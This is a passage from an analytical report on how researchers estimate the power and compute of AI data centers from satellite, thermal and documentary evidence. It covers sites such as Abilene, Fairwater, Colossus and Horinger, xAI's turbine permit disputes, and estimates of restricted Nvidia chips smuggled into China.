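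These numbers probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The largest error was bigger before the group tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model nearly always fits the data used to tune it better than it fits new cases. A fairer test would be to publish estimates for new sites and compare them with the real figures once the companies disclose them.

When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026. At the end of that July, only four of the eight buildings were running, with about 590 MW by Epoch's later estimates, and Epoch now thinks the last two started around November 1. Its forecast for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin was closer. It expected the first phase to start in March 2026, and Microsoft announced the start on April 16.

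### Fairwater and the wrong kind of fan

Epoch AI made a much larger mistake about Fairwater's power. It took the cooling units for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which keep water in closed pipes and transfer its heat to passing air. Cooling towers evaporate water, so they remove far more heat per fan than condensers do.

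The two can look alike from above. Tom's Hardware reports that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 m) across, slightly larger than the ones at Omaha. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 2 MW per fan, compared with the 15 MW of cooling capacity per fan in the model of Omaha. If the new estimate is right, the original was about four times too high, far outside the usual uncertainty range of a factor of 1.4. That range can hardly apply when the analyst has misidentified the equipment.

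The group noticed the problem because 1.5 GW was implausible. If the wrong model had given 500 MW, nothing about the building would have made anyone check again. The sources Epoch AI now lists for the site include company statements, regulatory filings and satellite images, but not the cooling model.

SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04*, from a company that sells data on energy sites, lists the two halls of the first facility at 72 and 42 MW. The total of 114 MW is less than a third of the new figure of 369 MW. The companies may be measuring different things, but neither source resolves the difference.

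Forecasts for the whole campus have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected a total of 3.3 GW across four buildings by late 2027, and warned that the estimate was more speculative than most. Microsoft then changed the plan, and by May 2026 satellite images showed it grading the ground for nine more buildings. Epoch AI now projects 11 buildings by mid-2028, with 2.26 GW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW in total at its default peak PUE.

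### Heim and Pilz's objection

Heim and Pilz objected in 2024 that images reveal little about a data center's chips or power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists replied in 2026, defending broad estimates of capacity and suggesting that analysts photograph a building before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show how many rows of cabinets the owner has planned.

Its own example was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility had labeled a satellite image of the site with the capacities of two substations, an existing one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. A later image showed a third substation about the size of the planned one, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility had also announced that xAI would receive an additional 150 MW, so the inference was about right. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise. A Federation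 of American Scientists analysis puts Epoch AI's estimates for the site at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The analyst who wrote the reply had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the reply was not fully independent.

Heim and Pilz were right about the chips, because no image would show whether a building holds chips from 2024 or 2028. The figures for Omaha therefore depend on purchase records and assumptions about timing. Whether they were right about power depends on whether they meant the power a site can use or the power it does use. Analysts can usually estimate the power a site can use within a factor of 1.4 if they identify the cooling equipment correctly. They cannot get actual use from an ordinary photograph, because a fan looks much the same at any speed.

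Their objection is also stronger where there are few documents. At Abilene, Epoch AI could check its count of chillers against permits and company reports. Without those documents, it would have had only an image and a model, and no way to detect a mistake like the one at Fairwater.

### What thermal images add

A data center can look finished well before it starts operating. Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete in a satellite image from March 24, 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operating at the site, about the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimated that the third and fourth buildings started operating in late May. A thermal image of their chillers could have shown more directly whether they were running.

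SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over Fairwater on August 20, 2026, two months after Microsoft announced that the first facility was fully operational. Some parts of the main cooling array were warm and others were close to the temperature of the surrounding air, so SynMax concluded that the hall was running at partial load. The flight took place around midday, when the sun had warmed the roofs and idle machinery, which made it harder to distinguish running equipment from idle equipment. The other hall has its cooling units on the sides, so SynMax could not tell from above whether it was running.

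Thermal satellites could image sites where nobody can fly a drone. The British company SatVu took thermal images at 3.5 m resolution with its first satellite, HotSat-1, before the camera failed. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* shows one of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the image shows which chillers and transformers are active. However, a cryptocurrency mine turns electricity into heat just as an AI data center does, so the heat shows that computers are running but not what they are computing.

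SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has the same 3.5 m resolution, on March 30, 2026. *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the satellite's first images that May, showing energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. The Federation of American Scientists mentions the satellite only as a subject for future research, and nobody appears to have published a data center estimate that uses its images. One of Omaha's large fans would cover only a pixel or two, so an analyst might see which banks of cooling units are on but could not examine a single chiller. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises monitoring "regardless of weather".

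### The turbines at Colossus

In Memphis, thermal images settled a dispute about whether gas turbines were running at xAI's Colossus data center. xAI announced Colossus in June 2024 and soon began installing the turbines because it needed more electricity than the local grid could yet supply. Residents noticed them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents several of the residents' organizations, asked the Shelby County Health Department on August 1 for any permits for the site, according to the center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The department had none. Later that month, the center wrote to the department urging it to investigate.

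xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. At the end of March, a volunteer flying organization called SouthWings took a photographer over the site for the center, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. The center calculated that together they could generate 421 MW, according to Oil & Gas Watch.

Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said that only 15 of the turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a second flight, this time with a thermal camera, since an idle turbine and a running one may look the same in an ordinary photograph. The results, released on April 24, showed that at least 33 of the 35 turbines were hot.

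An estimate based on the turbines would have overstated how much power Colossus needed. The turbines' 421 MW and the 150 MW that the utility was already supplying add up to 571 MW, almost twice the site's published capacity of 300 MW. Owners may install more generators than they need so that some can serve as backups.

The argument was about whether the turbines needed permits, and nobody seriously disputed the count of 35. Local officials said an exemption let the turbines run without permits for up to 364 days. A lawyer for the law center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported in June. At least 26 turbines were still on the site during a flight on June 15, according to *xAI is facing a lawsuit*. Two days later the law center told xAI that its client the NAACP, a civil rights organization, intended to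 sue.

The health department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines on July 2. xAI removed its unpermitted turbines and says it runs only those the permit allows, according to WREG, a Memphis television station.

xAI ran 35 turbines at its Memphis supercomputer without an air permit. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* cites the health department as saying that the turbines had no air emissions permit. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that xAI first sought permits six months after it started running turbines, and that none had a permit until July 2025. Both articles contradict the Federation of American Scientists, which dates permits for 15 turbines to 2024 and treats the other 20 as a breach of them, and Data Center Dynamics, which reported in April 2025 that xAI already had permission for 15.

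The mistake changed what the count meant, though not the count itself. An analyst who compares an image with a permit has to check the permit's issue date and which machines it covers. The same checks apply to the 12 turbines in the October 2025 image, which the Federation of American Scientists took as a sign that xAI was keeping to its limit. The permit also caps emissions, according to Hoodline's *Memphis Health Department Approves xAI's Gas Turbine Project Amid Environmental Concerns* (2025), and counting turbines can't show whether xAI meets that cap.

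The center appealed against the permit and the department's treatment of the temporary turbines. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) reports that the county's Air Pollution Control Board dismissed the appeal as moot after a seven-hour hearing on December 15, 2025. The board therefore did not decide whether xAI had broken the law by running the 35 turbines. The vote was 6 to 1, according to the Memphis Flyer. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable turbines need permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center.

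By then xAI had begun repeating the arrangement across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator had accepted that the turbines needed no permit because they were temporary and on trailers. For *'A different set of rules'*, Floodlight used a thermal drone to film them running. The NAACP sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines, and by October the number in dispute had reached 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state had meanwhile approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines.

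The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines at xAI's Colossus 2 data center, which it called a matter of "paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not decided whether to order xAI to shut them down while the case continues. xAI had said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, but Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that this could take at least a year.

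## Finding AI data centers where little is disclosed

Information about Colossus came from angry neighbors, a utility that published its plans and a law center that hired airplanes. Most AI data centers get far less attention, and probably more than half of the world's AI computing capacity is in buildings that Epoch AI has not yet mapped.

### How complete the map is

Epoch AI measures its coverage by dividing the total computing capacity of the sites it has studied by its estimate of the capacity of all AI chips in the world. In November 2025, it had studied 13 sites with a combined capacity of about 2.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e to customers. That is nearly 17%, though Epoch AI reported it as about 15%. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45%.

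The total comes from a separate database of chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI builds from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A chip counts toward the total once its maker has sold it, so analysts can estimate how much computing capacity they have not yet located.

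Epoch AI's 90% interval for the share it has mapped is 30% to 78%, so the sites it has not mapped could hold anywhere from 22% to 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The mapped capacity and the worldwide total, which is based on sales, are also not fully independent. For most sites, Epoch AI infers the chips inside from its estimates of what the owner had bought, and those estimates probably rely on much the same information as the sales total. An error in that information could push both numbers in the same direction without changing the percentage much.

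The missing 55% is not necessarily secret. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, confused coverage with secrecy when reporting the first estimate. Epoch AI had found roughly 15% of AI computing capacity, but Jacobs wrote that a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities accounted for that share.

Epoch AI's own rules exclude much of the remainder. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that started operating before 2024, even well-known ones. It mostly adds the largest sites first, and it still covers the United States more fully than other countries. Many of the omitted sites are on other lists. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Google publishes a directory of its data centers, and websites such as Data Center Map and Baxtel collect locations from permits and news articles, with varying accuracy.

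Small sites could account for much of the gap. According to Epoch AI, the 96 data centers on a recent version of its map have 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of 157 MW each. If that is 45% of the world's total, the rest is about 18.5 GW, equal to 370 sites of 50 MW. The true number could be quite different, partly because older chips do less work per watt, but the gap could exist without a few enormous secret campuses. The coverage figure doesn't distinguish sites Epoch AI hasn't yet added from sites being kept secret, so the claim that most of the remainder is merely unlisted is a judgment.

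### Searching without an address

Epoch AI found Amazon's data centers in Mississippi after reading in the press that some were in Madison County. Its analysts searched Google Earth images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched Amazon's in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

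The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to following construction at a known site, but doubts that analysts could use them to find data centers without a lead. The buildings may be too generic to recognize, they change little once finished, and recent images are harder to get than old ones. The Mississippi search is consistent with this view, because the press had already narrowed it to one county.

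A lead on where to look matters because data centers are rare among large industrial buildings, the same problem that misled investigators at the Syrian textile mill. If a visual test catches 90% of data centers and wrongly flags 5% of other sites, using it on 1,000 industrial sites that include five data centers will find 4.5 of them on average and raise about 50 false alarms.

Now suppose a newspaper names a county with 20 industrial sites, two of which are data centers. On average, the same test will correctly flag 1.8 data centers and wrongly flag 0.9 other sites, so two in three flags will be right. The flags are more reliable because there are far fewer wrong buildings to choose from, even though the analyst is no better at reading images.

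A second check can help about as much as a lead. If the analyst could check permits for all 54 flagged sites, with the same error rates, about four data centers and two or three other sites would pass. But this works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A chemical plant with cooling towers, a substation and emergency generators might pass both.

China's silo fields were easier to find than data centers, because little else in the desert looks like large domes spaced 3 km apart. Software that detects data centers automatically is still mostly an idea and would need a large set of training images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It might scan far more images than a person could, but at a 5% error rate it would produce false alarms faster than analysts could check them.

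### Ajman

Once analysts know where a site is, they can compare its builder's announcements with what is on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the project on October 15, 2024. It planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each and said it had already broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before supported the claim that work had begun.

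On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But in an image from April 3, the foundations were unfinished and much of the eastern end was bare ground. That image, taken 18 days before the announcement, can't quite disprove the claim, but later images made it much harder to believe. In late May and June, workers were still covering the dark foundation layer with what was probably concrete. By August 22, thin metal supports stood on much of the foundation, but there were none at the eastern end.

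The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but still thinks the company was either optimistic or trying to make the project look further along than it was. Khazna's schedule is some evidence against the second explanation. The company originally promised to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but its April 2025 update gave December 2026 for the first phase. A company trying to hide a delay would probably not have moved its own deadline back by more than a year in the same month. The new date is 26 months after the project was announced, within the 18 to 30 months that the Federation considers normal.

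### Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case because analysts have much less information about what is inside. Its location was never secret, since Huawei announced the project, and Global Times' *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023) shows a China Telecom employee at work in the same cluster. Epoch AI wanted to find out how much of Huawei's site was running and with how many chips, and published a report on November 6, 2026.

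In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI describes how it dated each building. Workers began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Two of the zones later received enough cooling equipment for AI chips, and the estimate includes only buildings in those two. The table gives the date by which each building was running, or the date Epoch AI expects it to start.

| Building | Running by | Main evidence | IT power added | Capacity added |
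|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | Moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | May 2026 | Moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | August 2026 | Moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimated) | Local government filing | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
| 6 | February 2028 (projected) | Time taken by earlier buildings | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so analysts can tell from a still image that a fan is turning. A moving blade is in a slightly different place in each color, which leaves colored traces. Epoch AI saw these traces on some of the cooling towers at each of the three running buildings, and all three also looked structurally complete. The dates in the table are the dates of the images, so the buildings may have started running earlier.

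In March 2026 Epoch AI also looked for water vapor. It saw what appeared to be vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Vapor depends on the weather, so its absence is usually weak evidence, but comparing two buildings at the same site on the same day makes it more useful. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. The cars add little because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, vehicles mainly show that staff are present.

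For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement that the building had finished its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

This puts the site at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish technology website's account of the report, gives some of the intermediate figures. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment and estimated that the four buildings with dense cooling, including Building 2, could support 286 MW. It used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

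The result depends heavily on how full Epoch AI assumes the buildings are. It multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area. Multiplying 286 MW by 76% gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects from the four buildings in December. But other companies also have data centers in the area, and Huawei's AI halls could be fuller or emptier than average. If they were full, the three running buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e. Epoch AI's usual range, a factor of 1.4 either way, would run from about 121 to 238 MW, which just includes the 224 MW figure.

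Epoch AI compared its power estimate of 286 MW with the capacities of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). The estimate falls between the two, but those capacities may not measure the same thing as the estimate. If they cover the whole site, including cooling, the substation could support only about 217 MW of computing equipment at a peak PUE of 1.4, and the generators about 164 MW. The checks make a very large error unlikely, but they can't show how full the racks are.

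The projection for Building 6 depends on more assumptions. To estimate when it will open, Epoch AI averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings at Horinger took and the 550 days that a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators from the new Ascend 950 series, and Epoch AI again used 76% of that number. At the projected 37,000 H100e, each new chip would have about half the peak speed of an H100, while Xataka puts the current 910C at about 76% of an H100. The new chip might still outperform the 910C in practice if it has faster memory, which H100e does not measure.

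Horinger is small by American standards, with 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Inner Mongolia also has a larger site, at Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100e, with chips "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including capacity rented abroad. Horinger would account for less than 2% of that total.

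Xataka sees the site as evidence that China is short of chips, not electricity. Partly empty racks would fit a chip shortage, but they could also mean that the area's data centers have too few customers.

### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in China's far west, reporters found companies' detailed plans for data centers but little evidence of what had been installed. Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for a July 2025 investigation. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 data center projects in the last quarter of 2024. The companies hoped to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which US rules barred from sale to China.

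About 70% of the planned computing power would go to a single compound near the desert town of Yiwu. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts the compound's share at around 80,500 chips. That is exactly 70% of 115,000, so the figure seems to have been calculated rather than taken from the documents.

Some of the plans were specific. Nyocor, an energy company based in Tianjin, planned to install 625 servers with eight H100s each. According to The Decoder's summary of *Bloomberg*'s reporting, the first phase would have 250 servers, which Nyocor would lease to an AI firm called Infinigence AI. The documents did not identify a source for any of the restricted chips.

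Bloomberg also confirmed a data center construction site outside Yiwu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts for AI computing services. This is good evidence that companies were serious about building data centers, but analysts can't tell from a construction site which chips will go inside.

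People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known of Chinese projects on this scale and did not believe any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 advanced processors. US officials thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, less than a quarter of the number planned. Nvidia objected that asking for restricted chips online was not the same as building a working data center.

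Companies may also have exaggerated their plans. Local authorities offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, which could have encouraged companies to list more powerful chips than they could get. But US officials might have missed some smuggling, and their estimate of 25,000 is not a count of what was in the buildings.

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that the planned chips reached Yiwu. In November 2026 Bloomberg found much more direct evidence of restricted chips at a data center in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The loan filings included the rack's serial number. Reporters entered it in a public warranty database, which listed the Taiwanese company Gigabyte as the maker and gave a model name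 that matched a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Unlike the Xinjiang approvals, which described equipment that companies wanted, the Shanghai filings described equipment that a company already had. A lender also has good reason to check that its collateral exists. But a serial number identifies only one rack, and Chinese media had described the Shanghai site as designed for up to 800,000 servers, so nobody could estimate the site's total computing capacity from that find.

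### Small, shared and converted buildings

The Federation of American Scientists mainly considers data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may be in cities or in existing commercial and industrial buildings, and may lack the features that make a large campus recognizable. When a company converts an old building, analysts also can't track progress by the land clearing, foundations and steel framing they would see at a new one.

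In a shared building, cooling units and generators may serve several tenants with different kinds of computers. An analyst could estimate the building's total power correctly and still not know how much of it runs AI chips.

Better chips make small buildings more important. A building of about 67 MW with the chips that Epoch AI assumes at Abilene would have as much computing capacity as all the running buildings at Horinger, which have two and a half times the power. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could together have significant AI computing capacity, and is expanding its use of satellite images and other data to look for them.

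Even a complete map of data centers would not show who uses their chips. Chinese companies get roughly a fifth of their AI computing capacity by remotely using data centers abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Analysts who search only China would miss those data centers, and a satellite image of a data center in Malaysia cannot show whether the company renting its chips is Chinese.

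## Estimating how many restricted AI chips reach China

Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in other countries, but they also buy chips that smugglers bring into China. Nobody has a count of the smuggled chips. The two main public estimates cover different periods, and each has a range that runs from less than half its central figure to more than twice it.

### Why nobody can count the chips

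*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, explains why so little direct data exists. Nvidia, which makes nearly all the chips in question, sells mostly to companies that build servers, and those companies often sell through several layers of distributors. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so they have little reason to find out where their products end up. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly limit what they can investigate inside China.

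Outside researchers are in an even weaker position because, unlike analysts of Russian weapons, they have no captured hardware to take apart, and people in China who help them risk punishment.

Smugglers have to find customers, and selling restricted chips is not illegal within China, so sellers advertise online and talk to reporters. Analysts combine these ads and press reports with trade records, leaks and court papers.

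### What listings and trade records can show

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, of which 57 were for complete servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or 98,400 chips, which matches their figure of around 100,000 as of December 2024.

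That total is very uncertain. Only some sellers on one of the sites, Baidu Tieba, said how much stock they had. The total may be too high because some listings were probably fake and one seller can run several storefronts, or too low because large deals probably never appear online and a seller may restock many times a year. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and the listings can't support much more than that.

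Shipment records work better when the sender declares the goods honestly. Nikkei Asia found from customs data that China and Hong Kong shipped over $570 million of US chips to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million in 2021. Grunewald and Fist also cite a Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, in six months.

Chips on their way to China are harder to track. Smugglers have relabeled shipments as tea or toys, so searching by product code or comparing two countries' trade figures would miss them. The first leg of the trip may also look legal. Until November 2026, companies in Malaysia and Singapore could generally buy advanced AI chips without a US license, so an accurate record of a sale to Malaysia did not indicate a violation.

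National totals are weak evidence of how many chips reach China. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, although founders had started only 300 AI companies in Southeast Asia since 2013, fewer than in Germany. They infer that a reasonable share of the chips was going to China. But the number of companies is a poor measure of demand, because a single cloud company can buy more chips than hundreds of startups.

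In 2022, before Washington restricted AI chips by type, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found from procurement notices that the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies were acquiring American chips despite rules against selling to them. Most later work is instead about chips that are themselves restricted. A notice can identify a buyer that a smuggler would hide, but, as with the tenders for data centers in Xinjiang, the chips it describes may never arrive.

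### The CNAS estimate

Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes in 2024. In one, many small sellers get chips through shell companies abroad. In the other, a few cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk, supposedly for their own data centers, and send some of them on to China.

| Input | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers in China | 38 to 150 | A Wall Street Journal count of about 70, roughly halved and doubled |
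| Chips per seller per month | 17 to 1,000 | Press reports of typical and large orders |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 | At most a quarter of the providers in four countries |
| Chips per front per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | Orders small enough to avoid press attention |
| Share that each front diverts | 40% to 99% | A rough assumption |

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from these ranges thousands of times and records the totals. It gives a 75% chance that small sellers were the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. The median is about 140,000 chips, and Grunewald and Fist describe the range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

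The geometric midpoints of the ranges, which suit quantities that vary this much, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller. Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips a year, which is close to the median.

The number of chips per seller is the weakest part of the estimate. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, sellers averaged only about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 70 sellers would have sold 14,000 chips. The model uses that average as the bottom of its range, because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and might have missed larger operations. This is a reasonable guess about a market with a few very big sellers, but it raises the central estimate to nearly eight times what the average alone would give.

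Grunewald and Fist are also inconsistent about how strong their evidence is. They write that it "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but elsewhere they call this only "more likely than not", which fits their model much better.

### The Epoch AI estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two separate estimates, one based on chips that disappeared from legal supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

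The first estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 that total 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. In the other, Epoch AI counts 111,000 H100e for chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

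Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that are false or exaggerated and for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Rough midpoints show how this works:

- The model assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China. The midpoint is about 106,000 H100e.
- It assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. The midpoint is about 55,000 H100e.
- The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000 H100e.
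- A further discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80%, reduces this to 153,000.
- If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as large, or about 612,000 H100e.

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e. The result depends mostly on the share of smuggling that has come to light, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its estimate of that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. With the midpoints above, a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million H100e, 60% would imply 255,000 and 80% would imply 191,000.

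The detection rate may be higher for chip smuggling than for crimes such as drug smuggling. Epoch AI points out that investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the records and find earlier shipments. But a smuggler who has never attracted attention doesn't appear in the data, so analysts can't tell from the known cases how many others there are.

For the second estimate, the group multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each sold. It used the CNAS ranges for 2024 and widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers for 2025. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, a period for which the Financial Times reported over $1 billion in smuggled chips. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up the total to include the rest. The median was about 700,000 H100e.

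Epoch AI reasons that the two estimates should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China. They do agree, but this supports them only weakly because their 90% ranges are wide, running from 180,000 to 1.6 million and from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The ranges would still have overlapped if the medians had been much further apart.

The group's method of combining the estimates also made the answer look more certain. It averaged random draws from both, which narrows the range because a high draw from one is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The resulting lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either estimate. This narrowing would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but both rely partly on the same press reports.

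### Comparing the estimates

A reader who sees "140,000" and "660,000" might think that Epoch AI found almost five times as much smuggling as CNAS. But one number counts chips in 2024, and the other measures computing capacity through 2025. Epoch AI also published its results in the same units as the earlier work:

| | Grunewald and Fist | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
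| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | No estimate | 480,000 |

The Epoch AI and CNAS estimates for 2024 differ by only about a quarter in the number of chips. They differ more in computing capacity because Epoch AI assumed that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or similar models, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, and an older A100 counts as about a third of an H100. In 2025 smugglers apparently moved many of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so capacity grew much faster than the number of chips.

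The two closely matching estimates for 2024 are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took the number of sellers and the chips per seller from CNAS for half of its estimate. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk made a third estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025, using the CNAS figure for 2024 as a starting point. If the CNAS assumption about sales per seller is badly wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

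Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's computing capacity. That share depends on how much capacity China imported legally or made itself. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100e in alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of that amount, which implies nearly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about 20% of the total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and nearly 60% at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

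The US officials' 2025 figure of about 25,000 restricted chips now looks too low. According to the Super Micro indictment, servers worth $510 million went to China in April and May 2025 alone. At the average price in Epoch AI's list, that would be about 16,000 chips from one scheme in two months. If the charge is true and the officials' figure is right, everyone else has sent only about 9,000 chips since 2022.

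### What the court cases add

Prosecutors can demand emails and bank records, so analysts can use their cases to partly check the estimates. But most of the charges remain unproven, and the court papers describe only the schemes that investigators caught.

Greg Lui's case shows why investigators need those powers. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips and came to about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). An outside analyst might have obtained that record and thought the export was lawful. But prosecutors also had an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official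 that all 27 servers had gone on to China.

The Earthmade order works out to about $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. Bloomberg's figures for the servers sent from India to Russia give about $33,000. At the Earthmade price, $300 million would buy around 8,500 H100s, though some of the chips were older A100s. The alleged smuggling took place mainly in 2023 and 2024, but Lui's company is not on the list of cases that Epoch AI published in April, so cases from those years are evidently still coming to light.

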